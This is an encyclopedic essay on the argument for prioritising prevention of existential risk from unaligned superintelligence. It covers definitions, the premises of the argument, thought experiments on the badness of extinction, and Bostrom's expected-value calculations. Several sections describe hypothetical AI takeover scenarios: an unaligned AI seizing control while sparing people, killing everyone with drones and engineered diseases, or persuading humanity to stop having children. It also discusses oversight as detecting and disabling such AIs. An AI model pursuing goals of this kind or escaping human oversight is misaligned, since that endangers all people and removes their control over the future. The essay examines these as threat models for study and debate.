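# Existential risk from unaligned superintelligence and the case for putting its prevention first

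## What the argument claims

Existential risk from unaligned superintelligence is the risk that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, will end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the broader idea of existential risk its academic definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways intelligent life on Earth might die out, along with nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts. A number of AI researchers have since come to share the worry, and some people conclude that preventing such a catastrophe should come before almost everything else. That conclusion depends on claims about both what AI will do and what is worth protecting, and people who agree about one often disagree about the other.

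### Superintelligence and alignment

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, the book defines it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A system that was better than anyone alive at science, running companies and planning wars would qualify.

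The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to building superintelligent AI. To illustrate the least one should expect from such AI, its *The Problem* asks readers to imagine a small nation made up entirely of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that one mind can have more of than another. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) replies that the danger may not depend on this question, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be threatening enough if they were in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

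Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to aim reliably at what people intend. It can fail in two ways. Developers may pick a goal that they would not have wanted had they foreseen how a very capable system would pursue it. Bostrom's early example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Or developers may pick a good goal but fail to get it into the system, which ends up with a different one. Specialists call the first a failure of outer alignment and the second a failure of inner alignment. MIRI regards the second as more basic, because developers train modern AI systems without designing their goals directly. Neither failure requires the AI to hate anybody, and MIRI compares such an AI to builders who give no thought to the crabgrass on a construction site.

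### Existential catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to bring intelligent life from Earth to a premature end or to permanently and drastically destroy its "potential for desirable future development". The risk is the chance of such an event, which is called an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts his definition.

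Several words in the longer definition exclude things that a reader might expect it to cover. Extinction has to be premature. If humanity achieves most of what it could have achieved and dies out when the universe runs down, Bostrom counts that as a success. The damage has to be permanent, so a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. And the definition speaks of intelligent life that began on Earth, where one might have expected *Homo sapiens*. Descendants who had changed so much that biologists would call them a new species would not, by that fact alone, amount to a catastrophe. (Whether AIs could count as descendants in this sense is a dispute of its own.)

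Under the second half of the definition, a catastrophe can be existential even if billions of people survive. The standard example is a permanent dictatorship. Suppose a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and uses it to set up a world government that no one can ever overthrow. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* points out that most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades. People living under them could still hope for something better, but a regime that lasted for millennia would remove that hope. The AI in this example does exactly what the group asks, so it is unaligned only in the sense that it works against people generally. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, likewise treats a group using AI to seize power as one possible form of human disempowerment.

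In the other standard example, the AI itself takes control of everything but lets people live. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, it might spare them because it cares about them a little, or because some other powerful party would reward it for doing so. People might then have food, medicine and company, but no say in their civilisation's future.

Writers disagree about whether this last case is an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, with a drastically smaller population for thousands of years; a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and a loss of control, in which AIs rule but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count only the first three as humanity failing to survive. Bostrom's definition would include loss of control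 if the AIs' rule permanently closed off most of what humanity could have become. This would fall under his category of "flawed realization", in which a civilisation reaches something close to the highest possible level of technology but permanently puts it to poor use. So two people can expect the same future and still give different probabilities of catastrophe because one uses a stricter definition. Bostrom also concedes that calling a future flawed requires a judgement about what a good one would contain, which makes the concept partly a moral one.

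### The argument step by step

Cappelen and colleagues consider an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. These premises only make a forecast. The case for putting prevention first also needs claims about how much the destruction would matter and what anyone should do. The full case is as follows.

1. The end of humanity would destroy something of very great value.
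2. Unaligned superintelligence could bring it about.
3. The probability that it will do so is not negligible.
4. People can lower that probability.
5. So lowering it should come before most other aims.

Premise 1 is a moral claim, so no test of an AI system could confirm or refute it. Philosophers argue for it with thought experiments, general theories of what makes an outcome good, and appeals to things most people already believe, such as that a disaster is worse if it kills more people. Many of the premise's defenders add up the happiness of future people, but the premise does not depend on doing so. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks everyone owes some loyalty to humanity's future as a vast shared project made up of science, the arts, the pursuit of justice and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom also mentions other grounds for the premise, such as a duty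 to pass on what earlier generations left in our care.

Premise 2 is empirical, and the word "could" makes it fairly modest. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarizes the reasoning behind it: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, they will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be competent enough to gain power, so AIs will steer the future in directions that are bad for people. Each step is a prediction. Experiments on existing systems and real incidents provide evidence about some of the steps, but the others rest on theory because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

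The probability in premise 3 is a degree of belief: the confidence a reasonable person should have given the evidence available now. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb, which some of the people involved worried might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but in 1945 there was a real risk in the only sense that could have guided a decision. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, so the evidence consists of expert judgement and attempts to break the question into smaller ones. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon, but the premise would hold even if the chance were far lower.

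Cappelen and colleagues identify four main ways humanity might survive. The science may prove too hard (a technical plateau); humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau); powerful AIs may have goals that keep them from destroying us (alignment); or people may reliably detect and disable the AIs that would destroy us (oversight). Any one of these safeguards is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. To estimate its probability, they multiply the chances of each safeguard failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances were one half, for example, the result would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent.

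The same list helps in assessing premise 4, that people can lower the risk. A technical plateau would protect humanity whatever people did, but bans, alignment and oversight depend on effort. The evidence about them is as much political as technical, and includes whether rival states can keep an agreement and whether safety methods that work on today's systems will work on stronger ones. MIRI is pessimistic but accepts the premise. It holds that a strong enough international ban would avert the catastrophe, though it has little faith in the technical routes for now.

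The conclusion, line 5, does not follow from the four premises alone. It also needs a principle for ranking aims, which is a second moral assumption and less visible than premise 1. Arguments on the other side of the debate often have hidden premises too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the reasoning of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses the danger, and labels each step as factual, definitional or evaluative. One evaluative step is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and an unstated factual step is that the claim about AI destroying humanity is extraordinary. Someone who denies either step can agree with Andreessen about every existing AI system and still reject his conclusion.

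The argument can also fail if its premises refer to different outcomes. Premise 1, as worded, is about the end of humanity. Evidence that an AI might seize control and leave people alive supports premises 2 and 3 only if they refer to existential catastrophe in the wide sense, and premise 1 must then be widened to match. Anyone defending the wider premise must show that a future under the AI's rule would also lose something of very great value. That is a separate claim and may be harder to establish.

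### Expected value

Most defenders rank choices by expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a $500 bicycle with a 10 per cent chance of being stolen this year carries an expected loss of $50. A $20 lock that cuts the chance of theft to 2 per cent reduces the expected loss to $10. The lock is worth buying because it saves $40 in expectation, even though nine owners in ten would have kept their bicycles without it.

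Bostrom makes the same point with a cave that may contain a hungry lion. A sensible person stays out if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, even without knowing that the lion is there. With superintelligence, the chance of disaster may be uncertain and any one person's efforts may have only a tiny effect, but these are multiplied by an enormous loss, the size of which depends on whose losses count.

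### Impersonal and person-affecting views

Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a happy life. On an impersonal view, the world contains less good than it could have, because that life is missing from it. On a person-affecting view, at least in its simplest form, nobody has lost anything, because the child never existed. The two views differ on whether there is a loss, but either can leave the couple free to choose.

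On the simple impersonal view in Bostrom's 2013 paper, the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it or whether that person already exists. The loss from extinction therefore includes every good life that would have followed, perhaps for a billion years or more. A person-affecting view counts the deaths of the people alive at the time, along with whatever they cared about and can no longer have. If an AI killed everyone next year, it would be the worst event in history on either view. But on the person-affecting view, the loss is of the same general kind as the deaths that disease and old age already cause, and one can weigh it against them.

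The choice of perspective can change the practical advice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that existential risk is the central concern from an impersonal perspective, while a person-affecting perspective emphasizes each individual's own risk of dying. He adopts the person-affecting perspective for the purposes of the paper and argues that people alive today could have reason to want superintelligence fairly soon, even at considerable risk, because it might cure what will otherwise kill them.

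### How strong a conclusion

"Before most other aims" is open to interpretation, and defenders of the argument do not all reach the same conclusion. The mildest version is that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile, just as the lock was worth its $20. This requires only a real chance of a serious loss and an affordable way to reduce it. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if its total probability were about 1 per cent.

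A stronger version makes prevention one of the world's top priorities. This requires comparing it with other uses of the same money and effort, because a worthwhile measure may still have to wait for a more urgent one. The best-known statement of this version came in 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which ranks AI equally with those dangers rather than above them.

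The strongest version of the argument is that prevention should override everything else. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) makes this claim in response to a survey about how people can build resilience in an age of AI. The respondent objected that the survey's questions assumed humans would continue to exist, and argued that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

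Bostrom's position falls between the last two and varies with the moral theory. He calls reducing existential risk a dominant priority under many theories that add up value across people, and a very important concern under many others. Under his maxipok rule, people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he considers even this a rule of thumb at best, because there are clearly other moral ends.

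Most of the disputes are about whether preventing the risk is overriding or only worthwhile. A doctor who treats malaria could accept all four premises, give money to AI safety research every year, and still deny that she ought to leave her patients to work on it. To prove her wrong, a defender of the overriding version would have to show that the value at stake is so large that even her very small effect on the risk outweighs the lives she saves, that expected value is the right way to compare the two, and that her obligations to her patients no longer bind her when the comparison favors leaving.

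## Thought experiments about the end of humanity

Nobody can observe what would be lost if humanity ended, so philosophers defend premise 1 mostly by describing imaginary catastrophes and asking which is worse. The most influential example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

### Parfit's two wars

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees on the order. Parfit wanted to know which step is larger, the one from peace to the smaller war or the one from the smaller war to the total war. He thought most people would pick the first step, and that they would be wrong. (Psychologists have since tested the prediction, as Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) describes.)

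In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the total war another 80 million. Measured in deaths, the first step is 99 times as large as the second, so anyone who agrees with Parfit must care about something besides the number of deaths. The other big difference between the wars is what comes afterwards. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for something like another billion years. The smaller war's survivors might have descendants for most of that time, but the total war would leave no survivors.

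The comparison works only if the survivors can rebuild, an assumption that Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* makes explicit. This assumption is doubtful for superintelligence, because an unaligned AI that killed 99 per cent of people and then kept control of the planet might never let the rest recover. In that case, the smaller catastrophe would cause most of the loss that the larger one would.

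Parfit thought two groups of people would agree with him, for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would say that the total war is so bad because it vastly reduces the happiness there could have been. Others care little about the sum of happiness and a great deal about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would say that the war is so bad because it prevents the highest achievements, which were still to come. Parfit expected the most progress in the least advanced of these fields, which he believed was non-religious ethics. Few people had been free to study it until very recently. Since the total war destroys both the happiness and the achievements, a reader who shares Parfit's verdict does not yet know which loss it depends on.

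### Dying out and being gone

Extinction involves an event, in which people die, and then a lasting condition, in which there are no people. Nearly everyone, including most of those who would like humanity to die out, agrees that the event is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short. People disagree about whether the condition is bad.

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, and the absence of people afterwards adds nothing to how bad it is. On a further-loss view, the absence of people is also bad, perhaps far worse than the deaths. On a pro-extinctionist view, the absence of people is better than their continued existence. On a graph of how bad a catastrophe is against how many people it kills, most philosophers on all three sides would draw much the same rising line until the last person dies. At that point the equivalence theorist's line goes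 flat, the pro-extinctionist's drops, and the further-loss theorist's jumps upwards, which corresponds to Parfit's second step.

The best-known argument for the pro-extinctionist view comes from the South African philosopher David Benatar. He argues that someone who exists has pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. If that person had never existed, the absence of the pains would be good, even with nobody there to enjoy it, but the absence of the pleasures would not be bad, because nobody would be missing them. In support, he points out that people do not grieve for the happy inhabitants an empty island might have had. Never existing therefore has an advantage and no drawback, while existing has both, so Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

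Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that if people must choose the better outcome, then on the antinatalist's view they are obliged to choose extinction, even if everyone born later would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. Most people will conclude that one of the steps is wrong. The most likely mistake is that Benatar treats the two absences differently. If the absence of pleasure is merely "not bad" when nobody is deprived of it, then perhaps the absence of pain is merely "not good" when nobody is relieved by it, and the advantage of never existing disappears. Benatar replies that his asymmetry explains why most people believe it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. Anyone who rejects the asymmetry needs another explanation of that belief.

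Suppose first that a superintelligent AI kills everyone with drones and engineered diseases over a week. All three positions imply that this would be wrong. Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, not because they are killed. Equivalence theorists can also explain why this catastrophe would be worse than its death toll suggests. People would know that their children, their friends and everything they had worked for were ending along with them, and they could not console one another with the thought that humanity would survive.

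Now suppose that the AI kills everyone in the same instant, without pain or warning. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we are not there to experience it, and an equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have to say that nothing bad had happened. Few do agree, and the usual answer, which Handfield adopts in *A good exit*, is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On that account, painless extinction takes decades of life from each of eight billion people and is still about the worst thing that has ever happened.

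Proponents of these views disagree completely about a third case. A superintelligence persuades everyone, honestly and without pressure, to have no children, and the last person dies of old age about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist has no objection, provided that the final decades are not miserable. Benatar would welcome the outcome. Sidgwick thought that one person's celibacy was harmless but that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", and most further-loss theorists would at least call it a tragedy. This is the least likely of the three cases. In the scenario that worries MIRI, an AI kills people who want to live, which is a reason to prevent it whatever one thinks about future generations. Theories about future generations matter when someone claims that preventing it is worth far more than saving eight billion lives.

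### The happiness of people who would have lived

The simplest reason to think extinction would involve a further loss is that future people would have had good lives. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson, who held a person-affecting view, rejected this reason. He thought that we should make people happy but have no moral reason either way to create happy people, because we owe nothing to people who will never exist.

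Defenders of the ground take the impersonal view, and cases in which a choice affects who will exist seem to support them. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Under one, the people alive in two centuries will flourish, and under the other, they will be miserable. The choice also affects who meets whom, and therefore which people will be born. The flourishing population seems better, even though none of its members would have been worse off under the other policy, because they would never have existed.

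Narveson's position also has a problem with misery. If the happiness a child would have is no reason to create it, the agony another child would have seems to be no reason not to create that child, yet almost everyone thinks it is. The opposite position, that good lives add up, implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Owen Clifton objects, in an abstract reproduced by Queen's University, that a dystopia with enough people could contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. Handfield reports that attempts to turn common beliefs about possible people into precise principles have led to contradictions, and that every consistent theory requires giving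 up something attractive.

Even if future happiness counts, by itself it gives people only a reason to keep humanity going, not a duty. Utilitarians arrive at a duty by adding that people must always do whatever has the best results. Without that addition, humanity might be like a couple who decide not to have a child who would be happy. They pass up something good, but most people think they are entitled to do so.

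### The value of humanity itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason to ensure humanity's survival that does not require counting lives. He suggests that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth caring about for its own sake, as many people think a great painting or a natural wonder is. On this view, the right response is to sustain humanity, which does not require a larger population.

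This explains Parfit's verdict in a different way. Burning 99 of a poem's hundred copies does some harm, but burning the last one destroys the poem. Similarly, humanity survives the smaller war, though badly damaged, but does not survive the total war.

It is less clear what "humanity" refers to here. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that many people, when pressed, would take it to mean just all the human beings now alive. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate body that outlasts its members, and they often build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. If what they value is the capacity for moral choice, for example, then something that is not biologically human could have it too. (Whether an AI could stand in for humanity on these grounds is a later question.)

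Frick's argument supplies a moral reason, but it is hard to judge how strong that reason is. People have a reason to save a burning cathedral, but nearly all of them would let it burn to get a family out. Humanity may be worth more than a cathedral, but the idea of final value doesn't establish how many lives it is worth. Someone could accept everything Frick says and still think that the first of Parfit's steps, in which 7.92 billion people die, is a greater loss than the second.

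### The need for successors

Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, whether or not humanity survives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why it should matter whether they have successors. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler answers that successors matter a great deal to the people who came before them.

Scheffler asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live out their natural lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In a variant, nobody dies early, but the human race has become infertile. He expects that many activities would lose their point for people who knew this. A scientist might see little reason to begin a thirty-year search for a cancer treatment, and others might struggle to care about reforming a constitution or writing a history. In a passage quoted in Boston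 Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense people's own survival matters less to them than the survival of the human race, because the prospect of everyone disappearing threatens their ability to treat other things as mattering more than the prospect of their own death does.

Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, had already argued that such claims are greatly exaggerated, since the significance of what people do does not depend on how long humanity lasts. His view fits some activities better than Scheffler's does. For example, a nurse who eases a patient's pain tonight has achieved something even if no one is alive in a hundred years. Scheffler's scenarios are most convincing for work that depends on other people continuing it.

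Handfield puts this into a small formula. The wellbeing of generation *i*, in a history of *n* generations, is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*),

where *p*ᵢ stands for the goods the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for those it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. One more generation can raise *s*ᵢ for the people who would otherwise have come last. But the stars will eventually burn out, so some generation has to be last in any possible history. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, infers that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity ends, although the people living near the end may have good personal reasons to mind. Handfield adds that those reasons always favour delay. Putting the end off benefits the generation that would have been last, and the people who take its place could not have escaped that position except by never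 existing.

The same formula shows how the reasons can lead people to act badly. If *p* is strongly negative for the next generation but *s* is still positive for the present one, people have a motive to create wretched successors for their own benefit. For example, the last colony around a dying star might have children who will suffer, so that someone will look after its library.

If Scheffler's point were only that people would despair, it would not apply to a sudden, painless extinction, which leaves no time for despair. It does apply if people's projects are worth more when successors actually carry them on, whatever people believe at the time. In either form, the reason rests on the interests of people who exist, so an equivalence theorist can accept it as part of the harm of dying out. It can also support a duty, because wrecking someone's life's work is a familiar way to wrong them.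 But it does not oblige anyone to have children, and it has little bearing on whether humanity should still exist in a million years.

### Keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism. He thought that people have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something rather better, because they value that particular thing and not just the amount of value it contains. The attitude extends naturally to languages, customs and ways of life, and Mogensen groups Cohen with Frick as someone who would apply it to humanity. It also gives people a reason to object to an AI that offers to replace human civilisation with a superior one.

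Handfield observes that Cohen's view works more like a constraint than a goal. Cohen wanted people to give priority to not letting existing valuable things be destroyed, however long they had been around, rather than to making valuable things last as long as possible. That seems closer to a duty than anything in Frick or Scheffler, but Cohen allowed that other considerations can override it.

The strength of Cohen's argument depends on what is being preserved. Handfield imagines a meteorite that will kill everyone. In one version, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence are destroyed too. In the other, they last some years longer in the empty world, but one person is kicked hard in the shins before the end. He cannot believe that preserving the paintings would justify the kick. If he is right, works of art that nobody will see give very little reason to avoid extinction, and Cohen's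 argument must depend mainly on practices such as singing, friendship and speaking Welsh, which cannot outlast the people who take part in them.

### What people owe

To call an outcome bad is to say there is a reason to avoid it. A duty is stronger, because someone who fails in it has acted wrongly, and usually a particular person is entitled to complain. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases morality on such complaints. In his version of contractualism, an act is wrong, roughly, if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it.

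The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to extinction in 2017. She considered four possible complaints. The first is that millions of people would never be born, but people who never exist cannot reject a principle. The second is that the world would lose its only known intelligent life, along with civilisation and the growth of knowledge. That may be a great pity, but on its own it does not burden anybody in particular. The third is that living people would suffer physical pain or die early, and the fourth is that they would suffer psychologically from knowing what was coming. Real people could make these last two complaints, and Finneron-Burns thought they were what could make extinction wrong. In her view, extinction would not be wrong if it had no unwanted effect on anyone alive. She could consistently add that an empty world would be worse than a full one, because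 that is a claim about value rather than wrongness.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Contractualism needs a person with a complaint, and these people would have one, though they are dead. It is less clear how much they can demand. A soldier who died defending a town in 1944 did so for its children and perhaps its grandchildren. Their growing up in peace would seem to honour his sacrifice, and he probably could not also demand that the town exist in the year 10,000.

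Under contractualism, AI companies have a very strict duty not to build something that kills everyone. Doing so would wrong every person alive, and the companies could not defend it by pointing to benefits for people who do not yet exist. Whether anyone could consent to the risk is a separate question. Contractualism gives much less support to the claim that the doctor treating malaria must leave her patients. She can easily avoid causing a catastrophe herself, and any duty she has to help stop others from causing one must be weighed against the complaints of patients who will die without her.

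### When an ending comes too early

Bostrom's definition counts extinction as a catastrophe only if it is premature, so it needs a standard for what counts as too early. The obvious model is a human life. When someone dies at thirty, people call the death premature partly because the person would probably have had many more good years, and partly because thirty is well short of a normal lifespan. Handfield compares Mozart, who died at 35, with Haydn, who lived to 77. Even if the two had achieved equally much, many people would think the longer life better, as if a life had a proper length.

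Unlike a person, a species has no normal lifespan. Lenman writes that today will look like our childhood if human beings go on for countless millennia, and like our old age if we disappear tomorrow. So comparing humanity to a teenager assumes we already know how long humanity would otherwise last. But a species' ending, like a person's death, is too early if a later one would have been better. The comparison has to be with a later ending because no species lasts forever.

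Projects have a more definite standard, because they have goals. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. People have made progress towards that goal and could make more, but extinction now would stop them partway. He compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which runners who died long ago share in the win. The goal has to be worth reaching, because having started a worthless project is no reason to complete it.

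Knutzen denies that this is really about happiness. He thinks that discovering how common intelligent life is in the universe would be a meaningful thing for humanity to do even if it made nobody better off. Readers who think that nothing matters except how well lives go will call it pointless. Knutzen has some sympathy with them but replies that they are only restating the assumption he set out to reject.

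Art is different, because it has no goal that would complete it. Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Knutzen therefore separates progress-value, the value of getting closer to a goal, from perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going. He uses only progress-value to explain why extinction would leave business unfinished. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, thinks this is too narrow. He argues that if a person's life can get its meaning from painting or helping others, humanity's history should be able to as well, and neither activity is ever over. Builders can finish the Sagrada Família, begun over 140 years ago, but there will still be buildings to design. Countries that have abolished slavery still have to enforce the ban.

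Knutzen and Masny also disagree about a humanity that had never started any great projects. Knutzen accepts that his explanation would not apply to it, while Masny thinks such people would have a reason to survive in order to start some. Masny seems right, since a young woman who has not yet found anything worth doing with her life can still die too soon.

Science, art, cultures and family lines are processes whose value lies partly in their continuing, but people judge their endings differently. When the last member of a family chooses not to have children, the line ends without reaching any goal, and hardly anyone thinks something has gone wrong. People do think so when a language dies out because a government forbade parents to teach it to their children, even though every language will disappear eventually. How long the process lasted seems to matter less in these cases than whether somebody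 stopped people who wanted to continue it. An AI that killed everyone would end nearly all such processes against the wishes of the people in them. If humanity chose to die out, that would be more like the end of the family line.

### How long and how large

Some defenders of premise 1 infer that if something is worth continuing, more of it is always better. This inference is natural for happiness, since each extra good life adds more of it, but it often fails for other valuable things.

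Handfield describes two possible histories for a species. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts for a fairly short period. In the other, a population the size of Swindon's, an English town, lasts far longer. Each life in the first history has a counterpart in the second that is exactly as good. The second history would be better if lasting a long time were valuable in itself, but Handfield sees no reason to think it is better. Masny makes a similar comparison between a history in which billions of people complete science in five decades and one in which they take five thousand years. If the effort and cooperation are equal, the two histories seem about equally meaningful.

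Continuing can even make things worse. The philosopher Thomas Hurka remarked that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights, which were respectable by other boxers' standards but far below his own. The same might be true of a civilisation that had passed its peak for good. Susan Wolf, who has written on meaning in individual lives, thinks that once a life is meaningful enough, the person living it may have no self-interested reason to add more meaning. Knutzen and Masny both allow that humanity's history could be like that.

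So valuing a process does not commit anyone to making it as long or as large as possible. But limiting its value also causes problems, as Parfit found when he considered limiting the value of happiness. On the view he examined, extra happy people in any one period stop adding value beyond a certain number, while every life not worth living makes things worse, however many there are.

Suppose that the good lives in a century can add at most 100 points, that each wretched life subtracts one point, and that one person in ten billion is wretched. If ten trillion people are spread evenly over a thousand centuries, each century is worth 99 points, for a total of 99,000. If the same people live the same lives in a single century, the total is 100 minus 1,000, or −900. Changing only when people live has turned a wonderful outcome into a terrible one. Parfit found this impossible to believe and named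 it the Absurd Conclusion.

A limit on the value of science avoids this result, because the limit comes from having a goal to reach, not from a quota for each century. Still, if achievement has a ceiling and suffering keeps adding up, a long enough future will contain more bad than good, and extinction will at some point be an improvement. Handfield expects that the reasons for continuing will eventually reverse anyway, because the universe will become steadily less hospitable. But that is billions of years away and no reason to accept extinction this century, when science is incomplete and most people alive want their children to grow up.

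A ceiling on the value lost in extinction changes how the loss grows with the number of future people. If the main loss is the happiness of everyone who might ever live, doubling the number of future people doubles the loss. If the main loss is the completion of science or the survival of humanity as such, doubling the number may add nothing. A person who values those things can think extinction a very great loss without multiplying that loss by the trillions of people who might live.

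### Intuitions as evidence

Thought experiments can show what someone cares about because they can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. A further variation on Parfit's wars helps to separate the happiness of future people from other reasons to prevent extinction. Suppose that the survivors of the smaller war recover but never number more than a million, and that they keep up science, music and decent government for as long as the Earth is habitable. Someone who counts future happiness should think that most of what the total war would destroy is still lost, because nearly all of the future people are missing, while someone moved by Frick or Knutzen should think that most of it has been saved.

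Judgements like these count against a theory that contradicts them, but not decisively, because everybody has to give up some of them to be consistent. People may also be horrified by extinction for reasons that are not evidence of a further loss. Those consulting their intuitions are alive now, with children and unfinished work, and an imminent end would horrify them even if Lenman were right that its date makes no difference from an impersonal point of view. The persuasion case partly removes this influence, since everyone in it dies content and of old age. People who still find it terrible have better evidence that they believe in a further loss, though they may be picturing their own grandchildren.

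Intuitions are especially unreliable about size. One extra death is vivid when it raises the number of murders from three to four, but not when it raises a war's death toll from 1,984,723 to 1,984,724. Parfit's comparison asks people to weigh 7.92 billion deaths against another 80 million together with the loss of up to a billion years of history, and there is little reason to trust anyone's immediate sense of how those compare. A person can be sure that the second loss is greater without having any idea whether it is twice as great or a million times.

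## Expected-value calculations for reducing existential risk

Anyone who thinks extinction is terrible because it would prevent so many happy lives needs a rough idea of how many. Bostrom estimated the number in two papers, and many later arguments about the stakes start from his figures.

### Counting future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started with the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could surround each star with computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that running one human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Such a civilisation could run

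10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Some readers will doubt that a simulated person is possible, so Bostrom also did the sum for flesh-and-blood people, ten billion to a star. The loss was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people alive today can realistically change the date of space settlement by decades at most. If the settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years in exchange. By the same arithmetic, a fifty-year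 pause in AI research would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by five millionths of a percentage point.

In 2013 Bostrom estimated totals for future life instead of rates. If humanity stays on Earth, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives. If biological people spread through the accessible universe, they could live at least 10³⁴ years in total. If most future minds run on computers, the total is at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

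### A hundred million lives

Bostrom's best-known calculation uses the smallest of these numbers. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

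10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million.

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one life from malaria. At that price, a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. If the same billion could buy Bostrom's tiny cut in risk, it would do 500 times as much good. It would do as much good as the nets even if it cut the risk by only one part in 50 billion.

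With computer minds the numbers become hard to take in. Bostrom gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considers a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's paper has 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low on his own figures. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, since either number dwarfs everything else a person could do.)

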